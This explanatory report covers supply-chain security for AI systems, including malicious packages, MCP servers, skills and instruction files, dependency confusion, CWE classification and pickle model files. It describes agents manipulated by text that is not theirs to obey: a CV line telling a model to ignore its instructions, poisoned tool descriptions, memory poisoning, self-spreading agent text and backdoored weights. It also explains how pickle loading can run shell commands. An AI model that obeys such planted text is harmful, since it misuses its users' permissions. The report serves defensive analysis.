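# Supply-chain security for AI systems, agents and their tools

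## The parts of an AI supply chain and how attackers use them

Supply-chain security is the branch of computer security that deals with components an organisation takes from someone else. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through a component, supplier or tool they already trust, altering it before they install it. Almost all software contains code that outsiders wrote, so software companies have faced such attacks for years. AI systems rely on more kinds of outside components. A company that deploys a language model often takes its weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) from another publisher, along with the training data that shaped them and the library that runs them. If the model works as an agent, meaning that it takes actions through tools, the company also takes tools and written instructions from others. It is an open question whether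 these additions bring new classes of vulnerability (families of flaws that share a root cause and therefore a kind of fix) or only new instances of old ones.

### Dependencies, registries and publishing rights

A dependency is software that other software needs in order to work. Programmers usually get dependencies as packages from a registry, a service where people publish artefacts (such as packages, datasets and model files) under names that others use to install them. JavaScript's registry is npm, and Python's is PyPI. A maintainer looks after a package and decides what goes into it. Many maintainers use a build pipeline, a series of automated steps often called CI/CD, to test the code, package it and upload it to the registry. To publish, the pipeline needs a credential, a token or key that lets anyone with a copy release new versions under the project's name.

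When a developer installs a package, the installer also fetches its dependencies, their dependencies, and so on. *Small World with High Risks* (2019), a study of npm, found that the average package in 2018 had 2.8 direct dependencies and about 80 indirect ones. *PyPitfall* (2025) traced 378,573 Python packages and found an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 indirect dependencies, though it counted the same package again each time another route led to it.

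These averages depend heavily on the sample. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 500 projects across ten package ecosystems and found 4.32 indirect dependencies for every direct one in npm, whereas the 2018 figures imply nearly thirty. The ratio was 24.70 in Java's Maven and 0.32 in CocoaPods, which serves Apple developers. The 52 open source language model projects in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) seem to average 39 packages each.

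Few people know every package their software depends on. When a tiny npm package called left-pad disappeared from the registry in 2016, more than five thousand packages that indirectly depended on it broke. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017), some of their maintainers did not know they used it.

### One coding assistant, part by part

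Suppose an insurance company uses a downloaded model to run its own coding agent, which writes, installs and runs software on developers' machines. The agent's main parts come from different people.

| Part | Usual publisher | What happens at the insurer | Permissions it acts with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Website owners, dataset publishers | Nothing runs; the data has already shaped the weights | None directly |
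| Weights | A model developer, or someone who modified the developer's model | A server loads the file and computes with it | The server's account |
| Serving library | An open source project, through PyPI | Runs as a program | The server's account |
| Coding agent or editor extension | An AI company, through an editor's marketplace | Runs as a program | The developer's account |
| MCP server | A software vendor, or any individual | Runs as a program; the model reads its tool descriptions | The developer's account, if it runs locally |
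| Skill | Anyone | The model reads its text and can run its scripts | Whatever the agent may do |
| Instruction file | Anyone who can change the project | The model reads it | Whatever the agent may do |

A larger product would have more parts. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security, also lists fine-tuning pipelines, embedding services (which turn text into numbers for searching), vector databases (which store those numbers) and the document collections that a model uses for reference.

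Training data and weights have no close counterpart in ordinary software. An attacker who tampers with them can change how the model behaves without inserting a program. The usual worry is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Weights should be inert numbers, but some model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads the file.

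The agent on a developer's machine is a more familiar target, and a valuable one, because the machine typically holds source code, cloud credentials and logged-in sessions, and some machines have a path to production systems. For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered a malicious version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It may have affected up to 5,000 people, according to Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reported that the extension surveyed the machine and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, which runs outward from the victim's computer and gives the attacker a way back in.

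An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. If the insurer keeps its passwords and keys in Vault, a product of the software company HashiCorp, it can install the server that HashiCorp publishes and documents in *Security model for Vault MCP server*. As Red Hat explains, a client component deals with the model and the server deals with the tools. Despite its name, an MCP server often runs on the developer's own computer, where it can read whatever the developer's account can read. A malicious web server, by contrast, runs on someone else's machine, so it can send its visitors bad data but cannot simply open their files.

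A skill is a folder containing written instructions, in a file named SKILL.md, and often scripts. Anthropic's *Why use Skills* describes how an agent loads one in stages. The name and description enter the model's context at startup and take up about 100 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). The main instructions follow when a task calls for them. The agent runs bundled scripts through a command shell without loading their contents into the context, so the model can run a script it has never read. The scripts can also have dependencies, as Red Hat (2026) points out, so installing one skill may bring in a whole tree of packages.

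The last part is the instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents follow when working on a particular project. A developer who downloads an unfamiliar project also gets its instruction file, and can get skills the same way. The Agent Skills documentation warns that skills inside a project may come from an untrusted source, and suggests that agents load them only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. It also describes a convention in which a project's skill overrides the user's skill of the same name.

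### Why a text file can be an attack

An instruction file contains no program and would be harmless in older software, but attackers can use one against an AI system through prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to assess whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

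The failure occurs because the recruiter's software joins the operator's rules, the request and the CV into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Nothing in that computation restricts which tokens the model can treat as instructions. Developers can make an attack harder by putting the CV inside tags or training the model to prioritize the operator's text, but neither method guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the CV.

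Older systems also mixed data with commands. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle at the right pitch could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the fix was a separate channel for the signals. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. The fix was to send the command and the typed values separately, so that the database never interprets the values as commands. David C argues that current language models cannot separate data from commands in this way and that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. In this view, a model is an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. The damage then depends on which tools the model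 can access.

A user installs a skill so that the model will follow it, whereas the recruiter never meant the CV to give orders. Even a perfect barrier between data and instructions would therefore let a malicious skill through, because its text is meant as instructions. Attacks can also have delayed effects. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and alter its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later.

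### Three steps from publisher to victim

These attacks follow the same steps whether the altered component is code or text. The attacker gains control of something upstream, users downstream accept it because they already trust its source, and it then operates with their permissions.

An attack on Microsoft's agent-framework, a Python package for building AI agents, shows all three steps. On 17 November 2026, someone released two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, through the official PyPI project. None of the reports collected in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains how the attacker got publishing rights. The attacker evidently still had those rights after PyPI quarantined the first version, because the second was released after that.

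Developers had little reason to suspect the package. It had the right name and publisher, and it still depended on the genuine core of the framework, so everything worked as usual. The malicious code was in a startup file that Python runs whenever it starts in that environment, whether or not anyone uses the framework. The code then collected what the developer's account could reach: environment variables with names containing words such as TOKEN or SECRET, and credential files for cloud services, Git, npm and Hugging Face. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services, though nobody has confirmed that it obtained any. If an npm token stolen in the third step of one attack carries publishing rights, attackers can use it for the first step of another.

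According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes and removed the second about eight minutes after its upload. TechRadar's figure of roughly 150 downloads is an estimate based on the package's average hourly rate.

There are many ways to carry out the individual steps. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) arranges 117 attack vectors in a tree, which 17 specialists and 134 software developers assessed. Four ordinary ones come up repeatedly in AI toolchains:

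- Lookalike names. The attacker publishes a package whose name resembles a popular one and relies on typing errors. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) gives "dajngo" as an example, after the Python web framework Django.
- Account takeover. The attacker gets hold of a maintainer's login or publishing credential and releases a malicious version under the genuine name.
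- Dependency confusion. A company uses an internal package, the attacker publishes a public one with the same name, and a badly configured installer picks the public copy.
- Install-time scripts. A package can include commands that the installer runs automatically, so the victim need not open or use anything.

Tensorlake is a platform that runs AI agents in isolated environments. In October 2026, a malicious release of its npm package ran a script during installation. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the platform's isolation was irrelevant because developers install the package directly on their workstations and build machines, outside the sandbox.

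All of these involve a malicious component, one that somebody altered or published in order to do harm. A vulnerable component instead contains an honest mistake that an attacker may or may not exploit. The two can require opposite remedies. The usual fix for a known vulnerability is to install the newest version, but in the Microsoft case the newest version was malicious, and the safe course was to go back to 1.26.0. Removing a malicious package is also not enough, because the attacker may already have the victim's credentials. OX Security, one of the companies that analysed the package, advised treating every secret within reach of an affected machine as compromised.

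### What developers of AI projects report

The cases above made the news, while *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026; first released in December 2025) examines the security problems that developers of AI projects raise among themselves. The researchers started with models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, and followed links from the model pages to GitHub projects, which gave them about 2.2 million discussions and issue reports. Only about 1% contained an explicit security term such as "vulnerability", so they trained a classifier to find security-related posts without one and ended up with 312,868 security-related posts. They read a sample of 753 and sorted what they found into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution.

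| Theme | Examples | Mentions of issues | Mentions of solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System and software | Crashes, unsafe file loading, exposed servers | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | Outdated or malicious packages, excessive permissions | 339 | 289 |
| Model | Prompt injection, malicious output | 164 | 33 |
| Data | Leaked data, contaminated training sets | 77 | 6 |

Ordinary software problems come up most often, partly because the study counts accidents as well as attacks as security issues. The largest single category, with 325 mentions, is incompatibility between files, frameworks or packages, which many security engineers would call bugs rather than security issues. Without these, system and software issues would still lead with 620 mentions. In the dependency category, developers complained most often about outdated packages with known vulnerabilities, and less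 often about malicious ones.

The shortage of remedies for models and data is harder to explain away. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers worked around a flawed model, for instance by rewording prompts, and rarely repaired it. The solution counts do not match the issue counts exactly, because developers sometimes fix a model problem in software, but six mentions of a solution is still very few against 77 mentions of a data issue.

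These counts are more representative of the sample than of the field. About half of the 753 posts came from Hugging Face, which supplied less than 3% of the full collection. The researchers also compiled their list of models in January 2025, a couple of months after the Model Context Protocol appeared and before Anthropic introduced skills, so the study has little relevance to either.

More importantly, developers can only report attacks they notice. When an attacker slipped cryptocurrency-mining code into releases of Ultralytics, a machine-learning package, users questioned the integrity of the PyPI version and downstream projects detected the mining. A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears, so its users have nothing comparable to report. The low counts for models and data are therefore weak evidence of how often attackers tamper with them.

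## Why new classes of vulnerability are expected

The expectation that AI toolchains will produce new classes of vulnerability rests largely on an analogy with open source registries. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Registries such as npm and PyPI let anyone publish a package under any unclaimed name.
2. Installers made reuse automatic, down to choosing a version and running setup scripts.
3. Registries added many of their trust rules, such as signed build records, only after developers had come to depend on these conveniences.
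4. Meanwhile, each convenience led to a class of attack that nobody had named. Open naming led to lookalike packages, setup scripts to install-time malware, and automatic version selection to dependency confusion.
5. AI toolchains also combine open publishing, automatic reuse and late rules, so they should produce unnamed classes of their own.

The history is selective, because people remember the conveniences that attackers exploited and forget the others. It also doesn't by itself support the prediction of new classes, because AI toolchains that merely share the registries' conditions should suffer the same attacks. A model hub where anyone can claim a name will attract lookalike model names, but that class of vulnerability is already known. The argument supports expecting new classes only if AI toolchains have something that the registries lacked.

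### Dependency confusion

Dependency confusion is a good example of a class of vulnerability that went unnamed for years. Many companies keep their private packages in an internal registry and get the rest from a public one. In February 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan published an account of what happens when both registries offer a package with the same name. According to BGR, he got the idea the year before, when he saw a manifest file, which lists the packages a project needs.

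Suppose a company's internal registry holds version 1.4 of a package called billing-tools. An attacker who learns the name uploads a different billing-tools to PyPI and numbers it 99.0. The company's build machine runs pip, Python's installer, with `--extra-index-url`, which adds a second registry to the search. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, noted that pip checks both registries and installs the package with the highest version number. Because the attacker chose that number, the attacker's code runs inside the company. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes the same attack for package managers in general.

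The designers of these installers in effect assumed that a name refers to the same package everywhere and that a higher version number means a newer release from the same people. Both assumptions are reasonable inside one registry, where each name has one owner, but they fail when an installer merges two registries, because the same name can have a different owner in each. The attack did not require a coding error in pip or a stolen password.

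CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack* reports that Birsan reached at least 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Yelp and Tesla. AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack* reports that several machines on Apple's internal network downloaded his npm package. The companies paid him more than $130,000 in bug bounties. Since one researcher reached that many companies, the number exposed was probably larger.

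No single patch fixed the problem. According to *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body, organisations repaired their own repositories or builds one at a time. With most package managers, they could also change a setting. For example, pip's `--index-url` replaces the public registry instead of adding to it, so pip looks for a given package name in only one registry. CNCF could not confirm that every package manager had an equivalent.

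Observers disagreed about what kind of problem it was. CNCF described the root cause as closest to negligence, because somebody had misconfigured the package manager. AppleInsider called it a flaw inherent in many popular installers, and Willison called it a new category of vulnerability.

### What AI toolchains share with registries and what they add

AI toolchains share many of the conditions that made earlier software supply chains vulnerable. Anyone can publish a model, an MCP server or a skill, and a coding agent can install packages without its user typing a command. Names can also collide. When a project's skill overrides a user's skill of the same name, a simple rule chooses between two artefacts that may come from different people, as in pip.

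The more distinctive additions are components that a model chooses at run time, natural language that works as code, and behaviour that nobody can determine by inspecting the weights.

*SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes static supply chains, which developers settle before deployment, from dynamic ones, which an agent assembles as it works.

| | Static supply chain | Run-time supply chain |
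| --- | --- | --- |
| When the choice happens | At build or deployment | While the agent is working |
| Dependencies | Libraries and binaries | Retrieved text, APIs and tools |
| Shape | No loops | Loops, because outputs can return as inputs |
| What attackers exploit | Flaws in code | The meaning of text |
| Upstream source | A verified vendor | Whatever the agent consults |

In one example, an AI travel agent has to book a flight to Berlin and a hotel near a conference there. It searches the web and finds a blog claiming that one hotel gives a corporate discount through an external API. The agent then downloads and runs a Python library that the blog recommends. Nobody at the company could have vetted the blog or the library before deployment, because nobody knew the agent would find them. An attacker can use this route without touching the model, its instructions or the company's servers.

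The table makes the static side look better than it is. npm and PyPI host many packages from unverified publishers, and dependency confusion worked because an installer chose between candidates at build time and preferred the attacker's higher version number. pip follows a rule that a company can look up, test and override with one option, but an agent often selects a tool because its description seems to suit the task. The tool's publisher writes that description. *SoK* uses the term "semantic masquerading" for descriptions that attackers tailor to common requests so that agents select the wrong tool.

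A company can respond much as it did in 2021, by limiting the agent to approved tools. That would stop the travel agent from running the unknown library, but not from reading the blog. Limiting it to approved web pages as well would defeat the purpose of letting it search.

An agent can write malicious text into a document, an email or its own memory, where it or another agent later reads it. This kind of loop has no obvious counterpart in a package's dependency tree. Yang and colleagues describe a "Viral Agent Loop" in which such text spreads from agent to agent without exploiting any flaw in code. Self-spreading software is old, but a worm made of ordinary sentences would be new, and a conventional malware scanner would have little to recognise.

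Backdoors are harder to discover in model weights than in code. With enough patience, a reviewer can find the lines in a malicious package that steal passwords, but cannot find a backdoor by reading billions of numbers. NVIDIA points out that poisoned weights are still a discrete artefact that people can track, so once somebody has shown that a particular file contains a backdoor, others can block it.

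### Three questions for deciding whether a class is new

Whether a vulnerability counts as new depends on how abstract the description is. Every attack in this field can be described as misplaced trust, which is a decades-old problem, or in enough detail to make it unique. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software and hardware weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, describes them at a level between these two.

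MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could contribute to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit to cause harm. For example, a web server has a vulnerability if visitors can download its password file by putting "../" in a file name. The weakness is the failure to confine file names to a permitted folder, which other products might share.

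MITRE arranges weaknesses by level of abstraction:

- A class weakness is very abstract and usually independent of any language or technology. "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption" is one.
- A base weakness is still fairly general but has enough detail to suggest specific methods of detection and prevention. The file-name problem, known as path traversal, is at this level.
- A variant weakness belongs to a particular type of product or language, such as a mistake with pointers in C.

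The base level, not MITRE's broader "class", is the closest match for the vulnerability classes at issue here. It suggests three questions:

1. Is the root cause one that existing classes do not cover?
2. Do the existing fixes leave it open?
3. Does it recur across unrelated products?

The question about root causes focuses on the underlying condition rather than the attacker's technique or the damage. Alec Summers, who leads the CWE project at MITRE, makes a similar distinction in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026). He argues that the industry tends to talk about vulnerabilities, whereas CWE focuses on what made the bad outcome possible. The question about fixes follows from the definition of a base weakness. It matters most in practice, because a company facing an old problem can buy or configure an old remedy. Recurrence shows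 that a problem is a pattern rather than one vendor's mistake.

Dependency confusion is a weaker example of a new class of vulnerability than its reputation suggests. It does recur, having affected npm, pip and Ruby's gem as well as dozens of companies. However, its root cause closely resembles that of a much older flaw, in which an operating system searches several folders for a program library and loads a copy that an attacker has planted in one of them. The remedies are also similar, since both remove places where strangers can put files from the search. Pip could already check downloads against recorded hashes, and this check would have rejected Birsan's packages at any company that used it.

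On a strict reading, the standard example of a new class is an old weakness that had spread to package managers unnoticed, which weakens the analogy. The example is still useful because companies that knew how to protect a folder search did not see that their installers needed the same protection. Some of the largest software companies in the world were vulnerable until somebody pointed this out. Registry history is therefore better evidence that AI toolchains will contain unrecognised problems than that those problems will have unprecedented causes.

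### How CWE classifies AI weaknesses

In April 2026, version 4.20 of CWE introduced a collection of AI-related entries. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list. Thirteen are general software weaknesses that often turn up in AI products, including command injection, path traversal, missing authorization and the unsafe loading of saved objects. Four are specific to AI:

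- failing to detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool an image or audio recogniser;
- failing to check a generative model's output;
- running a model with settings that produce too many errors;
- building prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions.

All four concern what a product does with a model's inputs, outputs or settings, and none describes training data or weights that somebody altered upstream. The list may have a gap, or MITRE may regard such tampering as an attack rather than a weakness, a distinction it admits is still difficult to make in AI. The count may also be out of date, because version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October, added 16 weaknesses, at least one of which concerns hardware design.

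MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry on prompts, dates from November 2024 and is the closest CWE comes to defining prompt injection. MITRE made it a child of command injection, the family in which outside text changes a command that a program is building. This placement supports the sceptics' view that the root causes are not new. But MITRE also gave it a separate base-level entry, which implies that it needs its own methods of detection and prevention.

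Those methods look weakest for tool descriptions and skills, where supply-chain security most depends on them. In one of MITRE's examples, a program accepts two CWE numbers and asks a chatbot to explain the difference between them. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after the second number, and the chatbot writes one. The suggested fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, which works because valid inputs have a rigid format. Tool descriptions and skills have to be free text, so no such filter can separate the good ones from the bad.

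MITRE rates proper sanitization of user-controllable input as highly effective, but acknowledges in the same entry that a model often cannot tell which language in a prompt is malicious. David C similarly argues that prompt injection lacks the clean fix that databases have. MITRE's high rating makes sense for narrow inputs such as CWE numbers, but it seems optimistic for a web page or a skill.

MITRE also advises that CWE-1427, the one CWE entry written for prompt injection, may be the wrong entry when a program builds its prompt from third-party sources it should not have trusted. In those cases, which include indirect prompt injection, the root cause might be a different weakness. Since supply-chain attacks usually involve third-party text, CWE-1427 may not cover the kind of prompt injection that matters most for supply-chain security.

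It is easier to establish that the same kind of vulnerability recurs. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities. One let prompt injection bypass the step in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that asks for consent before running shell commands. Another, in GitLab, let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. A third case, in the Eclipse Theia development platform, is close to a supply-chain attack. As GCVE describes it, Theia automatically loaded prompt templates from any project the user opened, and those templates could override its AI agent's system prompts, so an attacker only had to prepare a project and get someone to open it. These products are unrelated and come from separate organisations, though 19 is a small number for such a well-publicised problem.

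### The case that the problems are old

Many security problems in AI software have nothing to do with how models work. In *Securing the AI Agent*, a June 2026 report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, Yang, Zheng and colleagues examine the programs around a deployed model, such as the servers that run it and platforms for building agents. They find that the risks are often "mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence".

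Yang, Zheng and colleagues give several examples. Someone leaves a model server open to the internet without a password, and strangers use its expensive processors, copy its models or tamper with them. Another operator accidentally publishes a configuration file containing API keys. An attacker compromises a popular gateway library, which passes requests to model providers, and so puts malicious code in the path of every request it handles. In their view, the new element is the wide range of unmonitored software in which these failures now happen.

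Existing scanners miss these flaws for two reasons. They identify software by comparing its responses with known signatures, and the mainstream databases have few signatures for AI programs. They also check whether an installed version falls within a vulnerable range, which requires versions that they can put in order. The model runner llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, and a scanner designed for versions like 2.3.1 may give an error or the wrong answer. The fixes for the flaws are familiar: requiring a password, protecting the keys and installing the update. Adding signatures and improving version comparison would help scanners find these flaws, but it would not reveal a new class of vulnerability.

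*Securing the AI Agent* only partly supports the sceptics. It says that attacks through MCP tool descriptions have "no analogue in traditional software". These include tool poisoning, in which a malicious description steers the model, and rug pulls, in which a tool changes after the user has approved it. The claim is too strong for rug pulls, since a package that turns malicious in an update does much the same thing. It is more convincing for tool poisoning, because ordinary programs do not change their behaviour after reading a library's documentation. Tencent's lab also built the scanner that the report presents, so it has some interest in portraying the field as new. The report's remarks on mundane mechanisms deserve more weight because they run against that interest.

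MITRE further supports the sceptics by noting that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities ultimately come from weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software. It also doubts that the mixing of instructions and data is as fundamental as AI researchers think. CWE describes most weaknesses by a product's insecure behaviour, whether it comes from the design, code, configuration or data. In this view, a product that leaks a secret because a model followed instructions in a malicious document has much in common with one that leaks it because of a programming error.

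The objection is that the two leaks differ in how they can be fixed. A programmer can correct the faulty line of code and test the result, but prompt injection has no known comparable fix. If the kind of fix defines a class, that difference should matter more than the similar behaviour.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The strongest evidence for a new class of vulnerability would be incidents in which the victim had followed all the conventional advice. Suppose a company had pinned its components, verified their publishers, installed its updates and kept its credentials safe, and an attacker still took control through a tool description or a backdoored model. The case for a new class would be strong if investigators found the same cause in several unrelated products and the company could not have borrowed the remedy from older software.

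The case against expecting new classes of vulnerability would be stronger if investigations kept tracing attacks to stolen credentials, missing passwords and ordinary malicious code. The finding that most malicious skills reuse old malware gives that case some support, although old malware can arrive by a new route. The deciding question is whether the old controls, applied properly, would have stopped the attack.

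Counting recorded vulnerabilities will not settle whether AI brings new classes of them, because the main public catalogue may leave out flaws in models. This catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), assigns an identifier to each known flaw in a product. NVIDIA argues that models fall outside its scope because most attacks on them exploit expected behaviour, with a possible exception for deliberately backdoored models. The people who run the catalogue have also struggled with this boundary. *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (CVE Program, 2025) reports that a survey on assigning identifiers gave "surprisingly mixed results", and that the programme's AI working group says most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. That may be true, but a catalogue that rarely accepts flaws in models would give the same impression even if it were false. The problem also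 affects studies built on the catalogue, such as *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), which sorts the records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI.

Expert opinion has a similar limitation. In August 2026 the security foundation OWASP published a new edition of its ten leading risks for language model applications, and practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports few recorded incidents. Either practitioners overrate the risk, or attackers have not yet needed prompt injection because stolen passwords still work, or victims fail to notice the attacks. The ranking alone does not show which explanation is correct.

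One well-documented new class of vulnerability would confirm the expectation, but no number of ordinary incidents can refute it outright, because there might be a new class that nobody has found yet. Sceptics can reasonably ask for a time limit. Dependency confusion went unnoticed for years in widely used installers before Birsan described it, so a year or two without a new class in AI toolchains would prove little. A decade of heavy use in which existing remedies were enough for every serious incident would be good evidence that the expectation was wrong.

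## Model files that run code when they are loaded

A trained model in a computer's memory is a collection of Python objects made up of arrays of weights, the layers that use them, and various settings. To share it, a developer has to serialize it, which means converting the objects into a sequence of bytes that another computer can use to rebuild them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) distinguishes data-based formats, which describe the model and leave the loading library to build it, from code-based formats, which contain instructions for rebuilding it. Pickle is code-based, so a pickled model contains a small program that runs on the computer of everyone who loads the file.

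### How a pickle rebuilds an object

The program runs on the pickle virtual machine, a simple interpreter that comes with Python. *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) describes the machine's main working memory as a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to and take from at the top. The machine also has a memo, a numbered store for values that the program will need again. The program cannot branch, so the machine carries out its instructions in order and returns the value on top of the stack when it reaches STOP.

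Most instructions just put a number or a piece of text on the stack. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, single out three groups that matter for security:

- Import instructions fetch a Python class or function by name.
- Invoke instructions call a class or function with arguments from the stack.
- Alter instructions change an object that already exists, for example by adding an entry to a dictionary.

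Harmless models need all three. Suppose a developer saves a single weight, 0.5, under the name "bias" in an OrderedDict, the dictionary class in which the popular library PyTorch keeps a model's weights. Leaving out the memo, loading the file goes like this:

| Instruction | Group | What it does | Stack afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLOBAL | Import | Fetches the class OrderedDict | The class |
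| EMPTY_TUPLE | Routine | Adds an empty set of arguments | The class, no arguments |
| REDUCE | Invoke | Takes both off, calls the class and adds the result | An empty dictionary |
| BINUNICODE | Routine | Adds the text "bias" | The dictionary, "bias" |
| BINFLOAT | Routine | Adds the number 0.5 | The dictionary, "bias", 0.5 |
| SETITEM | Alter | Takes off the text and the number and stores them in the dictionary | The dictionary, with bias = 0.5 |
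| STOP | Routine | Returns the dictionary | Nothing |

Programmers can also choose which function rebuilds an object. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, Python runs it when saving the object, and the method returns a function and some arguments. Pickle writes both into the file, and Python calls the function when somebody loads the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class that uses this method to load its weights from a separate file. This flexibility lets pickle save almost any Python object, but it also makes pickle dangerous.

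### Where an attacker's call fits

GLOBAL fetches OrderedDict in the example, but the machine doesn't restrict what GLOBAL can fetch. An attacker can use it to import a function that passes text to the operating system's command shell, put a command on the stack as the argument, and call the function with REDUCE. The command then runs with the victim's permissions before the model has finished loading, even if the victim never uses the model.

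The attacker can add these instructions to a genuine model and leave the rest intact. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) did this with 1,000 harmless models from Hugging Face and discarded any altered file that failed to load, so a user loading the remaining files would have seen no obvious sign of trouble. An attacker can also use Alter instructions to change objects outside the model, including ones that affect what a later instruction imports.

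Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about pickle back to 2011, and Python's documentation tells users never to unpickle data from an untrusted source. That advice is hard to follow on a model hub, which is designed for strangers to exchange files.

### How much pickle is still in use

Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories (projects' collections of files) in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures describe different populations, so they don't show that use fell by four fifths in about a year. Both studies counted a repository as popular if it had at least about 1,000 downloads a month, but Kellas and colleagues included 16,661 repositories of any age, including old models that people still download, while the 10,023 in the later study were all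 new. The methods also differ, though this probably matters less. Kellas and colleagues went by file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues checked the files that Hugging Face had no scan result for, and excluded 580 of 10,125 candidates that did not need pickle.

Most publishers of popular new models avoid pickle, but users of older models still encounter it often. Applegate and Kellas report that monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. The 2.1 billion figure overstates the exposure because about 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered a safer format, and the count doesn't show which file people loaded. Repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

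Developers of recent language models mostly publish weights in safer formats than pickle. But Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that other people had trained further and shared with an extra pickle file recording the training settings.

### Formats that contain only data

Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement that contains no instructions. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes its layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which is written in JSON, a common text format for data, and lists each array's name and number type. Everything after the header is raw numbers. The weight in the example above would take up one entry in the header and a few bytes at the end. The loading library copies the numbers into arrays, and no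 part of the file can name a function for the library to call.

GGUF, which appeared in August 2023, is a data-only format like Safetensors. It is designed to load and run language models quickly, and keeps a description of the model in the same file as the weights. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in either format, and independent auditors have reviewed Safetensors.

The drawback of this safety is that a Safetensors file can't store the model's architecture or any custom code, so users have to get those elsewhere, normally from a library they have already installed. When a model needs unusual code, its publisher may put a script in the repository, and then users are again running a stranger's program. The security company HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release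 and included a loader script that fetched password-stealing malware. Storing the weights in Safetensors would not have prevented that. A data-only format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves, since it preserves the numbers exactly as the attacker left them.

Some formats are designed to store a complete model as data, which is harder to do safely. Keras, a library for building neural networks, describes a model's structure in JSON and has a "safe mode" that blocks embedded Python code. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and other tools advertised as secure that save whole models, and found six previously unknown flaws that let a file run arbitrary code. These included the first officially recognised vulnerabilities in Keras's safe mode. JSON is only text, but the library has to build what the text describes, and allowing the wrong object can be as useful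 to an attacker as pickle's import instruction.

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the file format cannot guarantee safe loading. This is right for formats that rebuild complete models, but loading is less of a problem with Safetensors, which is safe because it can represent so little. Their survey of practitioners found that people tend to trust settings with reassuring names, so a flawed safe mode is worse than an accurate warning.

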